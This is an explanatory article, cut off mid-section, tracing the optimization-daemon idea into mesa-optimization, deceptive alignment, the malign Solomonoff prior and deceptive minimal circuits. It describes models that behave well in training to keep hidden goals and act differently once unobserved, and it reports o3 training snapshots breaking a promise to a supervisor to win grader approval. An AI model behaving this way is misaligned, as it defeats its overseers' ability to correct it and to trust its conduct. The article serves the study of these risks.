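# Optimization daemons: unintended optimizers arising inside a search process

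## What an optimization daemon is, and how the term became "mesa-optimizer"

An optimization daemon is an optimizer with its own goals that arises inside a search for something else, or as the product of that search. The idea belongs to AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it. In the standard example, natural selection favored genes only for how well they got copied, but it produced humans, who pursue many things besides copying their genes. People who worry about daemons think AI training could go the same way, with developers searching for a system that scores well on a task and getting one that scores well while pursuing something else.

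Suppose a shop owner wants a good sales clerk, so she tries out each applicant for a week and keeps whoever sells the most. Her hiring method is a search process, a procedure that picks candidates by how well they score on a criterion. Optimization pressure is how strongly the procedure selects for that criterion, so picking the best of five thousand applicants applies much more of it than picking the best of five. The clerk she hires is an optimizer, a system that searches among options for those that score high on some objective. He tries different pitches and keeps using the ones that earn him commission. During the trial week his commission and her sales rise together, so she can't learn from the trial what he will do once the pitches that earn him the most commission are no longer the ones that bring her the most sales.

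Unlike a daemon, the clerk was already an optimizer before he walked in. The search process starts with parts that optimize nothing, such as strands of DNA or random numbers in a neural network, and builds a daemon from them.

### The daemon on Arbital

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea in *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the article only to "probably in 2016".

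In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection optimized DNA for building organisms that replicate that DNA. In one lineage, selection was strong enough to produce DNA that specified a brain, which could itself choose actions for their consequences. Such brains spread because their goals at first correlated with reproductive fitness. Further selection then gave brains the ability to create and share ideas. Their capabilities increased sharply, their circumstances changed, and human goals no longer reliably correlated with DNA replication.

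The general claim is that a system under enough optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer. Yudkowsky calls the new optimizer a daemon of the old system, especially if it is powerful, more powerful than its parent, or misaligned with its parent. The term therefore also covers an optimizer that shares its parent's goals. In this usage, humans are daemons of natural selection.

In the article's AI example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the human range of abilities, heavily optimizes one of its own internal subsystems. A daemon arises there and takes over the whole AGI. Its goal is something that used to correlate with the amount of available RAM, the computer's working memory. This could happen if versions of the subsystem that took more memory performed better, so the AGI kept those versions and eventually kept one whose goal was to take memory.

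Humans, the one daemon we know, are much kinder than natural selection, but Yudkowsky argues that this gives no reason to expect an AGI's optimization to develop into anything humane. His argument rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Human kindness came from the particulars of human evolution.

Yudkowsky wants at least one of four conditions to hold wherever anything applies optimization pressure:

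1. The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and the developers know this reliably. Yudkowsky thought every system of the time seemed to qualify, except on the knowing.
2. The solution space is too restricted to contain a daemon, however hard the search pushes. The example is a three-layer neural network without recurrence (loops that feed a network's output back into it) and with less than a trillion neurons.
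3. The AI understands optimization and the daemon problem well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons. A rule against one particular type of daemon may fail, because a search that runs into the rule tends to settle on the nearest thing the rule permits.
4. The AI creates reasoning subagents only if they share all of its goals and safety properties. If the original has a low impact on the world, optimizes gently, obeys a shutdown button and works only on its current task, then each subagent must do the same, must obey the same button, and must not optimize too hard in combination with the original.

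This list fits modern training poorly. Developers now put enormous optimization pressure on very large networks, and nobody can measure whether that pressure is too weak to produce daemons. Restricting the solution space works against what developers are paying for, since a language model that writes out long chains of reasoning and runs its own code is close to a general-purpose computer. The demands that an AI understand the problem, or build only faithful subagents, assume that whatever does the searching is already intelligent. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters step by step toward a better score, has no such understanding, so ordinary training can rely only on weak pressure and a narrow solution space.

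The comparison with evolution is older than the term "optimization daemon". On 31 December 2003 Wei Dai, an early contributor to the ideas behind digital currency, asked the SL4 mailing list why humans are "not faithful servants of our genes", in a message that Dai has since republished as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI*. Dai argued that genes had controlled us through built-in desire, which birth control bypasses, and through philosophies, learned in childhood, that justify having children. Rival ideas had been weakening those philosophies since the printing press. Dai argued that a superintelligent AI would escape its built-in constraints just as easily. Dai blamed fast-spreading ideas more than Yudkowsky later did, and so suggested keeping AIs from discussing philosophy with one another. That suggestion is the one part of the message that Dai now thinks has aged badly.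 Dai thinks MIRI "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016.

"Daemon" was the working term for about three years. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts in February 2017 on whether ideal or maximally efficient agents would have a daemon problem. She guessed that maximally efficient agents would develop something like an immune system against it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, extended the concern to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every program able to produce the data, and to the smallest circuits that solve a given problem.

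### The 2019 definitions

The replacement came in June 2019. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, called the daemon framework "potentially misleading" and wrote that they hoped to supplant it. Their complaint was that the term had grown out of discussions about humans and evolution and carried anthropomorphic connotations. (They kept evolution as an illustration all the same, with a footnote asking readers to treat it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.)

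"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because although a human searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, the cap itself runs no search. Most image classifiers are not optimizers either, for the same reason.

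The training process that searches for a good model is the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective. If the model it finds is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion for choosing outputs is the mesa-objective. "Mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta", because a meta-optimizer sits one level above the optimizer it tunes and a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the optimizer that found it. Hubinger and colleagues gloss the word as Greek for "below", though in modern Greek it means "inside", which also fits.

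The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that performed well, not one that a programmer wrote. For example, an agent might earn reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score there, but they lead the agent to different places in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. The inner alignment problem, as the paper calls it, is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The more familiar outer alignment problem is to choose a base objective that matches what the programmers want.

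Hubinger and colleagues stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole trained network, insofar as the network implements an optimization process, and not a separate agent inside it. The base optimizer is normally a simple algorithm such as gradient descent, which has no intention of creating a mesa-optimizer.

Why would training produce a model that searches, when it could produce a bundle of good reflexes? The paper answers with a toy model. Suppose an environment has *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. It can spend *f(x)* of those bits on a model that performs *x* bits of search each time it runs, and the rest on tuning the model's fixed responses. The tuning has to stretch over all *N* situations, while search at run time goes entirely into the situation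 at hand. The best choice is then

*x\** = argmax over *x* of [ (*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x* ]

If *f* is smooth and rises ever more steeply, the maximum lies where *f′(x)* = *N*, the point at which one more bit of search requires *N* more bits of training. Suppose, for illustration, that *f(x)* = *x*² and *P* = 100. An environment with two situations then calls for 1 bit of search out of a total of 50.5 bits per situation, and one with ten situations calls for 5 bits out of 12.5. More diverse environments therefore favor search in this model. Hubinger and colleagues concede that the model makes many questionable simplifications, and they add that a penalty on running time should favor reflexes. They also noted that developers in 2019 used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which also favored reflexes. This second consideration is weaker now that reasoning models use a lot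 of computation on each answer.

### Deceptive alignment

"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer scores well in training because doing so serves some other goal. The paper's example is an agent on a small grid with a corner A and a corner B. The base objective is to reach A, but the agent's mesa-objective is to reach B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can modify the agent only after the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two, training leaves its objective alone and it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this therefore does best by its mesa-objective if it goes to A until training ends.

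Three conditions have to hold. The mesa-optimizer needs an objective that extends across parameter updates, or it has no reason to care what training does to it. It needs some model of the objective it is being selected for. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually, or it has nothing to gain by waiting. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. The grid example shows only that they are possible, and it assumes an agent that already knows the rules.

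### What the new term gained and lost

The term "daemon" combined two questions that the 2019 vocabulary separates: whether the trained model optimizes at all and, if so, whether its objective matches the base objective. The separation is useful because researchers can study what kinds of task or architecture lead to search without first deciding whether the resulting optimizer is misaligned.

"Mesa-optimizer" covers less than "optimization daemon" did. Solomonoff induction keeps a weighted mixture of all programs and never settles on one, so it is unclear what "the learned model" would refer to there. The 2019 paper addresses Solomonoff induction only through a citation, alongside its remark that a search for the shortest program that solves a task might plausibly return an optimizer. If a mesa-optimizer is by definition the whole network, the term also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's RAM-hungry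 daemon, which takes over a larger system from within. The same is true of the self-reinforcing patterns that John Wentworth later called demons, which require no intelligence.

"Mesa-optimizer" replaced "optimization daemon" anyway. For a while, the LessWrong Wiki used both terms in adjacent sentences, describing humans as "optimization daemons" of natural selection and saying that AGIs might produce "mesa-optimizers". A later version, LessWrong Wiki's *Mesa Optimization*, gives "optimization daemons" as a former name.

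### Harmful goals without search

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, argued in *Selection vs Control* that the 2019 definition covers only selection, one of two things people mean by optimization. A selection process can generate many options, score them and keep the best. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile correcting its course, acts in one world and gets one try, and it may contain no representation of its objective. By the 2019 definition the missile has no goal, even though it is dangerous. Demski later called the corresponding kinds of learned model mesa-search and mesa-control.

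A trained network can appear to pursue a goal without doing any search. Suppose training rewards a small network for opening chests in a game where keys are scarce. The network can learn simply to head for the nearest key. In a level with plenty of keys and few chests, it will then keep collecting keys as though it valued them. Humans are the field's favorite example of a mesa-optimizer, but on a strict reading they may not be one, because nobody has located an explicit objective function in the brain.

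Hubinger and colleagues partly concede the point. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but they admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Evan Hubinger defended the definition on practical grounds on the podcast AXRP in 2021. A model that searches and a model made of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then diverge in new situations. Predicting which one training will produce therefore requires asking which kind of internal machinery the training process favors, and that requires a description of the machinery.

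That is a good reason to study search, but not to think that harm requires it. The objection is right on that point. Search plausibly makes a system more competent in unfamiliar situations. A planner with a bad goal can work out new ways to reach it, whereas a key-collecting reflex just misfires. We don't know how capable a system can become without search, partly because nobody can say exactly what counts as search.

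### What trained networks show

Evidence of learned search and evidence of a learned goal are therefore different things, and at present they come from different experiments.

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered meta-learning research, in which networks appear to learn their own learning procedures, the nearest thing to a mesa-optimizer. That evidence was weak. A network that tries several slot machines and then sticks with the one that pays best looks as if it is learning, but any decent policy for that game responds to what it observes. Stronger evidence came in 2025 from Thomas Bush and co-workers, who studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and that had been given no planning algorithm. They found that the network represented where the agent would go and which way it would push the boxes well before the moves happened. When they altered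 those representations, the agent's behavior changed to match. The plans formed in a way that resembled a search from both ends of the problem. The network comes close to meeting the 2019 definition, although an explicitly represented objective is harder to identify. It is also benign, since its plans served to solve the puzzle.

The best evidence for a learned goal that conflicts with the developers' wishes is from July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies the goal of pleasing the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes this goal available in every task. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval looks the same as one that pursues the developers' intentions. The researchers, from Apollo Research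 and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one coding style and the user or developer prefers the opposite, and a second copy on the same material with the preferences swapped. The difference in how often the two copies use a given style measures how much the model follows the grader's preference over the user's or developer's.

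They applied this to successive snapshots of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader trended upward over the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and a fictional EU regulation, the difference stayed small and comparatively flat. The most striking test concerned honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and cannot finish its task without that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

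| Snapshot of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The measurement also gives the expected result where researchers already know the answer. When Redwood Research trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests, the gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. However, the o3 snapshots are not the model that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The method measures only behavior, so it can't show whether the model searches internally.

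The experiment bears on only one of the conditions for deceptive alignment. The late snapshot evidently had some model of what its grader rewards and acted on it, even against its developers. The experiment could not show whether the snapshot had an objective that extended across parameter updates, or whether it expected the pressure to end, because a model whose goal is approval would respond to the documents in the same way as one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

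## Agents inside Solomonoff induction

A predictor that considers every possible computer program is already considering programs that contain agents. In a 2016 blog post called "What does the universal prior actually look like?", Paul Christiano argued that those agents could end up controlling its predictions. Unlike the brains and planning networks in the earlier examples, these agents don't have to be built by natural selection or training.

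### Prediction by every program at once

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It starts with every program that outputs such a sequence and gives each one a weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit of length halves the weight. These starting weights are the Solomonoff prior, or universal prior. As data arrive, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match, and the probability it gives to each possible next bit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs predicting that bit.

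Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only two programs survive. One is 5 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 8 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. (Really, infinitely many programs survive. The formal definition in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also mixes programs that give probabilities with ones that print a fixed sequence, but the weighting works in much the same way.)

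*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives a strong guarantee for the method in two lines. The lower the probability a predictor gave to the actual value of a bit, the greater its loss on that bit: 1 bit of loss for a probability of 1/2, 10 bits for 1/1,024. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program in it by at most a constant, which is the program's length when its weight is 2^(−length). With that weight, if a 700-bit program generates the data perfectly, the mixture's total loss never exceeds 700 bits.

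That limit still allows seventy occasions on which the mixture gives the true outcome a 1-in-1,024 chance, and it doesn't restrict when they happen. If someone relies on the predictor for one crucial decision, one of these failures could happen then.

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, adapted from Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Everything below is therefore argument about an idealized predictor, and nobody has observed the behavior it describes.

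### How agents get into the prior

Imagine that people feed the predictor the bits from a camera and plan to act on its forecast of what the camera will record next. One program gets the data right in the obvious way. It simulates our universe, finds the camera in it and prints what the camera records. Call this the honest program. Christiano's argument is about a rival to it:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, because simple rules can produce rich behavior.
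2. In some of these universes life evolves, and intelligent agents gradually take control of most of what is there. This may take an absurdly long time, but the prior has no penalty for running time.
3. The agents work out their own physics and find it simple, so they infer that programs simulating their universe have a lot of weight in the prior. They also work out where in their universe a short program would be likely to read off its output.
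4. They study other universes to find people who use the prior for important decisions, and they reproduce those people's data at the places where a program might read it.
5. A program that reads from one of those places now matches the camera. It goes on matching until a decision that the agents care about, and then it gives whatever forecast serves their goals.

Christiano calls such agents consequentialists because they choose outputs for their effects on the world. A prior that they influence in this way is "malign". Their plan resembles deceptive alignment, since they predict well now to gain influence later. They arise differently from the daemons in Yudkowsky's Arbital account, where heavy optimization pressure turns a system into an optimizer. In Solomonoff induction, the hypothesis space contains the agents before any data arrive, and the data only change their weight.

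The shortest description of a camera feed could involve simulating an alien civilization. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) makes this idea less strange with an invented version of Python in which programmers must type every character of code ten times. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, and quoted text is exempt from the rule. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to type exec with each character repeated ten times, then put the rest in quotation marks as ordinary Python. If the new language had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it. A simple universe containing agents might be a similar shortcut for describing the camera feed.

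Xu estimates how short a description of such a universe could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. Hobbyists who compete to write the shortest code have fitted the rule into 6 bytes, which by one competitor's estimate hold about 4 bytes of information. Xu guesses that a starting pattern able to produce intelligent life would fit in an 8-by-8 box, which adds 8 bytes, and allows 2 more for choosing a cell to read. The total is roughly 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the weak part of the estimate, because nobody has found one that produces life of any kind.

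Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then turn malign without anyone writing the betrayal into it, because the program simulates a universe whose inhabitants decide on the betrayal themselves. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly.

### Counting the bits

Whether the agents get any influence depends on whether their program is shorter than the honest one. Here is an example in which every number is invented:

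| Bits needed for | Honest program | Program with agents |
|---|---|---|
| The universe it simulates | 400 | 150 |
| Where to read the output | 300 | 50 |
| Agents who bother to try this | 0 | 10 |
| Our camera, out of everything the agents might imitate | 0 | 480 |
| Total | 700 | 690 |

The 10 bits in the third row mean that about one such civilization in a thousand tries the scheme. The agents' program is 10 bits shorter overall, so it gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the other program. If only these two programs were left, the agents' program would have 99.9% of the total weight.

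This result depends on the assumed figure of 480 bits. If the agents picked universes and places within them at random, they would need the same 700 bits to find our camera that the honest program spends on describing our universe and locating the camera in it. The table subtracts 220 bits because the agents skip every sequence that no one will use for an important decision. If it subtracted only 200, their program would be 710 bits long and the honest one would have 1,024 times its weight.

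Xu suggests that the agents care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, namely those whose version of the prior happens to favor them. (There are many versions because the length of a program depends on the language.) Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough for the agents to try to influence. Together, these give a discount of 30 to 40 bits, which is less than the 80 bits needed for even the smallest universe in Xu's range. The agents can increase the discount by ignoring places where no one makes decisions, such as dust clouds and the insides of stars, but no one has a reliable figure for how much this adds.

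Xu also points out that the data behind such a decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so 1,000 bytes for a universe would seem trivial by comparison.

That comparison shows little, though, because both programs have to account for the same million bytes, and their relative weights depend only on the difference in their lengths.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2025) disputes the discount. The agents are supposed to sample from important worlds and broadcast what they find, but the paper argues that a program could sample from the same worlds without the agents. By the table's figures, that program would also need the 480 bits, but it would replace the agents' other 210 bits with a definition of "important". If the definition took 100 bits, the program would be 580 bits long, shorter than both of the others, and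 it would contain no agents who could betray anyone.

Christiano had already replied to a version of this objection. He argued that a definition of importance has to pick out decisions that people make with one particular version of the prior, and that specifying those decisions directly may well take more bits than specifying a universe where life arises and works out which decisions they are. He agreed that everything depends on these constants. Neither side can calculate them, but the case for the agents looks optimistic because, as Cohen and Hutter note, the agents must be undeterred by the resources required, the likely futility and never finding out whether the scheme worked.

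Cohen and Hutter write about imitation learning, in which a system learns to predict what a human would do. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a conspicuously bad imitator. They rebut six arguments, including Christiano's, and conclude that a good imitation learner would give the agents' hypothesis very little credence. They add that if that hypothesis were the simplest explanation of the data, we ought to believe the same about our own lives. They also report that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI that people will actually build.

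### What the agents could know

Cohen had objected on different grounds in 2021, arguing that malign programs do not make up the bulk of the prior. Most definitions of the prior use Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer that do their work on one tape and write their results on another. Agents inside the computation live on the work tape and can't see the output tape. They can't learn from their world which events produce output, and for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0. Cohen concluded that the agents can't deliberately control the output. If they suspect that someone is running them as a predictor, their safest course is to carry on as normal, since a wrong prediction would end their influence.

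Christiano answered that the agents' signal only needs to be more likely to be read than an ordinary camera's. A rule that happens to read one camera on Earth is very strange. Many more rules would pick up a signal built to be noticed, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter, and the agents can send many such signals at once. They can also pursue the scheme with a probability of only 1%, which adds about 7 bits. Cohen replied that each gamble of this kind replaces sensible behavior with a random choice, and that the bits add up until writing the desired behavior straight into the program would take fewer.

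Christiano seems right that control is possible in principle, because the honest program also needs a rule for extracting a signal from physics. Cohen's point about the running total still holds.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised another problem in August 2024. The prior is uncomputable and the agents live inside computable programs, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use some practical approximation. But a practical method would favor programs that run quickly, so it would give very little weight to a program that simulates a whole universe before it outputs anything. The agents can therefore influence only the true prior, whose users they can't simulate.

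One commenter replied that manipulation rarely requires a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without simulating the government. Nostalgebraist accepted that such shortcuts might exist but doubted that small errors would stay small here. The agents' approximation has to include people whose own approximation includes the agents, and so on. An error at one level might change everything above it, and nobody has shown that it wouldn't.

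Rival civilizations might also cancel one another out. Xu replies that a program's weight falls so steeply with its length that one simple universe may dominate any given decision. If none does, Xu adds, a hundred equally matched civilizations could each act with a 1% chance and take full control when they do.

### Whether the prior is at fault

Xu calls the Solomonoff prior "very strange", but Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argues in a review of Xu's post that a more sensible prior could be attacked in the same way. Kosoy thinks the attack needs only three things: a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to work out what kinds of civilization arise in simple universes, and what Kosoy calls cartesianism. A cartesian reasoner looks for theories of its own observations, so each theory has to explain both how the world works and why the reasoner sees it from a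 particular spot. The theory that someone is deliberately simulating that spot is then a strong competitor, because it gives a simple explanation of why the reasoner sees the world from there.

Kosoy therefore expects the problem to affect any sufficiently powerful cartesian AI, including one built from neural networks. A commenter objected that intelligent humans don't reach such conclusions, and that ordinary doubt about grand cosmic arguments protects them. Kosoy answered that we don't yet know enough about other possible universes, and that a theory using simulators to explain the exact constants of physics would be much harder to dismiss. The argument is informal, and Kosoy leaves the formal analysis for later.

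David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) makes the argument without the programs. In its example, humanity must choose between going to war with some aliens and giving in to them, and asks a superintelligent Oracle which choice its President will approve of ten years later. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulations of such moments take few resources to run and probably far outnumber real ones, that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens', and that they will therefore show it an approving President if it recommends surrender. So it recommends surrender, honestly predicting that the President will approve.

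Matolcsi's main diagnosis is that the humans should have asked for probabilities weighted by stakes. Even if most copies of the Oracle are in simulations, the decision matters far more in the real world, where large parts of the universe depend on it. In the Solomonoff version, simulations get their weight from a short description instead of a large number of copies. Matolcsi thinks that the technical apparatus mostly distracted people, and that probably none of this matters in practice, at least in the medium term. Charlie Steiner expressed a similar attitude in the title of a 2022 post, "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

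*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) is the newest entry in *Malign Prior Arguments*, Abram Demski's index of the debate on LessWrong. Wyeth, a former skeptic, had assumed that Solomonoff induction reasoned correctly, so that if it gave simulators serious weight, we should too. Wyeth now sees a flaw in Solomonoff induction. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is a computation inside it. Solomonoff induction does not assume this and gives no preference to hypotheses on which its data reach a predictor rather than a random speck of dust. Simulators who care only about decision-makers apply that preference automatically.

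Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed, and guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, supply enormous computing power and contain people who care a great deal about other universes. Each important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis, though Wei Dai points out that simulators could keep restarting from an untouched copy.

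### Attempts at repair

If the flaw is that Solomonoff induction doesn't account for being a computation inside the world, the natural repair is to build a version that does. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* follows this idea through several rounds. The new predictor would estimate which of the universe's predictors it might be, given its data. Aliens could then build huge numbers of such predictors, feed them the same data that ours has seen, and follow it with bits the aliens choose. Most predictors with that data would belong to aliens, so ours would have to assign most of its probability to being one of theirs.

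Teaching the predictor to disregard simulations wouldn't be enough, because the aliens could use real planets stocked with life and run as zoos. Another proposal is to give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, much as Matolcsi later recommended. But someone would have to specify which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything about it. Aliens could exploit any mistake by giving their zoos control of regions that only look valuable. The post is pessimistic about specifying this correctly, and reports that Christiano was too.

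Xu instead considers hiding which version of the prior people use. People could let very precise historical data determine the version, so that agents elsewhere would have to simulate that history in detail to know which version to target. This fails if some universes have computing power to spare, or if the agents can coordinate across universes.

The remaining proposal is to penalize programs for the computation they use, since simulating a universe takes a lot of it. *Some problems with making induction benign* argues that this probably wouldn't work either, because a program can be influenced by aliens without simulating them. It can reason in general terms about what aliens would probably do, and that reasoning can be short and fast.

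## Whether the smallest circuit can be a daemon

Christiano blamed the trouble with Solomonoff induction, whose prior ignores running time, on "too much compute". In *Open question*, a short post from May 2018, he asked whether the opposite extreme, a search that selects only for using as little computation as possible, can still produce a daemon.

He asked this about Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of gates joined by wires that carry 0s and 1s. Each gate does one simple operation, such as AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Signals never loop back, so each gate works only once per input. A program can repeat one line a million times, but a circuit that does the same work needs roughly a million copies of the gates for that line. The number of gates therefore measures the amount of computation, so even a universe with a very short description would take an astronomically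 large circuit to simulate.

The minimal circuit for a problem is the one with the fewest gates that solves it to a given standard. Christiano's example is the smallest circuit that predicts his behavior at some level of accuracy.

### Skipping to "yes"

Christiano suspected that a minimal circuit, the smallest one that does a given task, can't be a daemon. Suppose, for illustration, that a daemon has 1,000 gates, of which 900 make predictions and 100 compute whether predicting well would serve its goals. Throughout the test, those 100 gates always output "yes". Replacing them with a wire fixed at "yes" gives a 900-gate circuit that predicts equally well and has no mechanism for deciding to stop, so the daemon wasn't the smallest circuit.

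He didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic training also favors simplicity. He hoped that working on it would produce concepts for the harder cases.

Christiano credited Jessica Taylor with exploring the related intuition that whatever a daemon knows is already present in the computation that runs it. In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Taylor imagines an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilization and ask for a design. The aliens might supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots that serve alien values.

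In her formal version, a rocket design is a string of bits. A hash function scrambles the string unpredictably, and the design works if the result starts with 100 zeros. About one design in 2^100 works, so the agent can't find one by guessing, but it can easily check whether a given design works. The aliens know two working designs, one honest and one treacherous, and they send the treacherous one. The agent uses it because it prefers a treacherous rocket to no rocket.

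The agent loses only because the aliens know something it doesn't. But the agent is running the aliens, so an ideal agent would know whatever they know and pick the honest design for itself. Twelve days later, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, Taylor doubted that this always holds. She expected agents to have an immune system instead, which would use some of their resources, as a whale's defenses against cancer do. This overhead could compound if subagents have subagents of their own. If each of ten levels multiplied the total by 1.1, the agent would need 2.6 times the resources.

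Minimal circuits are an easier case than Taylor's agents because a smaller circuit only has to exist, and nobody has to extract the daemon's knowledge efficiently.

### Two obstacles to a proof

Christiano considered the lack of clear definitions the most serious difficulty. One commenter tried defining a daemon as a circuit that does more optimization than its problem requires. Suppose the problem is to approximately predict an agent that pursues a goal but makes random slips. The smallest circuit won't memorize the slips, so it will pursue the goal more effectively than the agent does. This definition would make the circuit a daemon even though it only left out noise.

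The other difficulty is that someone could scramble a daemon cryptographically, so that no feasible procedure can separate the gates used for prediction from those used for scheming. The natural way to prove Christiano's conjecture is to give a procedure that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit, but no efficient procedure can do this for a scrambled daemon. A commenter correctly pointed out that the procedure doesn't have to be efficient, since the conjecture only requires that the smaller circuit exist. Even so, scrambling rules out most of the obvious proof strategies.

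### A person with time to spare

Another commenter answered Christiano's question with a counterexample. The circuit has to predict what Paul will say if he gets a question and *n* steps to think about it, for any *n* up to *k*. An obvious design chains *k* simulators, each of which advances Paul by one step, and adds a selector that outputs what he says after step *n*. A circuit without the selector, which always outputs what Paul says after step *k*, has fewer gates.

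Take *k* = 10, and suppose a training question allows Paul three steps. He settles on an answer by the third step and repeats it for the seven steps he wasn't supposed to have, so the smaller circuit gives the right output. Paul does this for every question that could come from training. When he gets a question he can tell is not from training, he uses the seven extra steps to replace his answer with one that serves his own purposes. The circuit then outputs this as what he would say after three steps.

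One objection is that if Paul's answer never changes in training, the circuit could use one simulator and drop the other nine. This objection holds if he can answer every training question in one step. But if some questions take him all ten steps, the circuit needs all ten simulators, and he has steps left over on every easier question.

The example shows that the circuit without a selector is smaller than the obvious one, but doesn't prove that it is the smallest. A smaller circuit might leave out the part of Paul that recognizes training questions. The commenter answered that if Paul is a neural network, that part also contributes to his ordinary answers and can't simply be cut out. But a minimal circuit has to be smaller than every alternative, including ones that nobody could reach by cutting pieces out of Paul. The task also asks for a simulation of an agent, so finding an agent in the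 solution is less surprising.

Even so, the example exposes a weakness in the "skip to yes" argument, which assumes that scheming always requires extra gates. A circuit needs enough gates for its hardest inputs, and some of those gates are not needed on easier inputs. A daemon that schemes using only these idle gates does not make the circuit larger.

### Upstream and downstream daemons

In the same discussion, Wei Dai drew a distinction that people still use, remarking that the problem with evolution was too little computation, while the problem with Solomonoff induction was too much. Early humans couldn't have worked out how to maximize their reproductive success, so evolution gave them stand-in goals such as eating tasty food and making friends. Dai suggested that a minimal circuit built to match human performance might save gates by using such stand-in goals, and would then keep pursuing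 them in environments where they no longer helped.

Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to good performance in training, as eating led to reproduction. A downstream daemon pursues something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival, and performs well as a means to that end. The RAM-hungry daemon in the Arbital article is upstream, while a deceptively aligned model is downstream.

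The "skip to yes" argument works only against downstream daemons, as Christiano acknowledged. An upstream daemon does not reason about whether to perform well, so there is no such reasoning to remove. If Dai is right, selecting for small circuits may even encourage upstream daemons.

Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely but also much easier to deal with, because developers can test a system in a wider range of situations and see where its goal differs from theirs. A downstream daemon has a reason to pass those tests. Dai observed that MIRI seemed more worried about upstream daemons. Christiano replied that people at MIRI usually describe daemons that start upstream and become downstream as they grow more capable, and that without that change it would be hard to be so pessimistic about wider testing.

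### Joining many tasks into one

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (September 2019), Evan Hubinger argues that minimal circuits can be deceptive if two assumptions hold. The post came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance.

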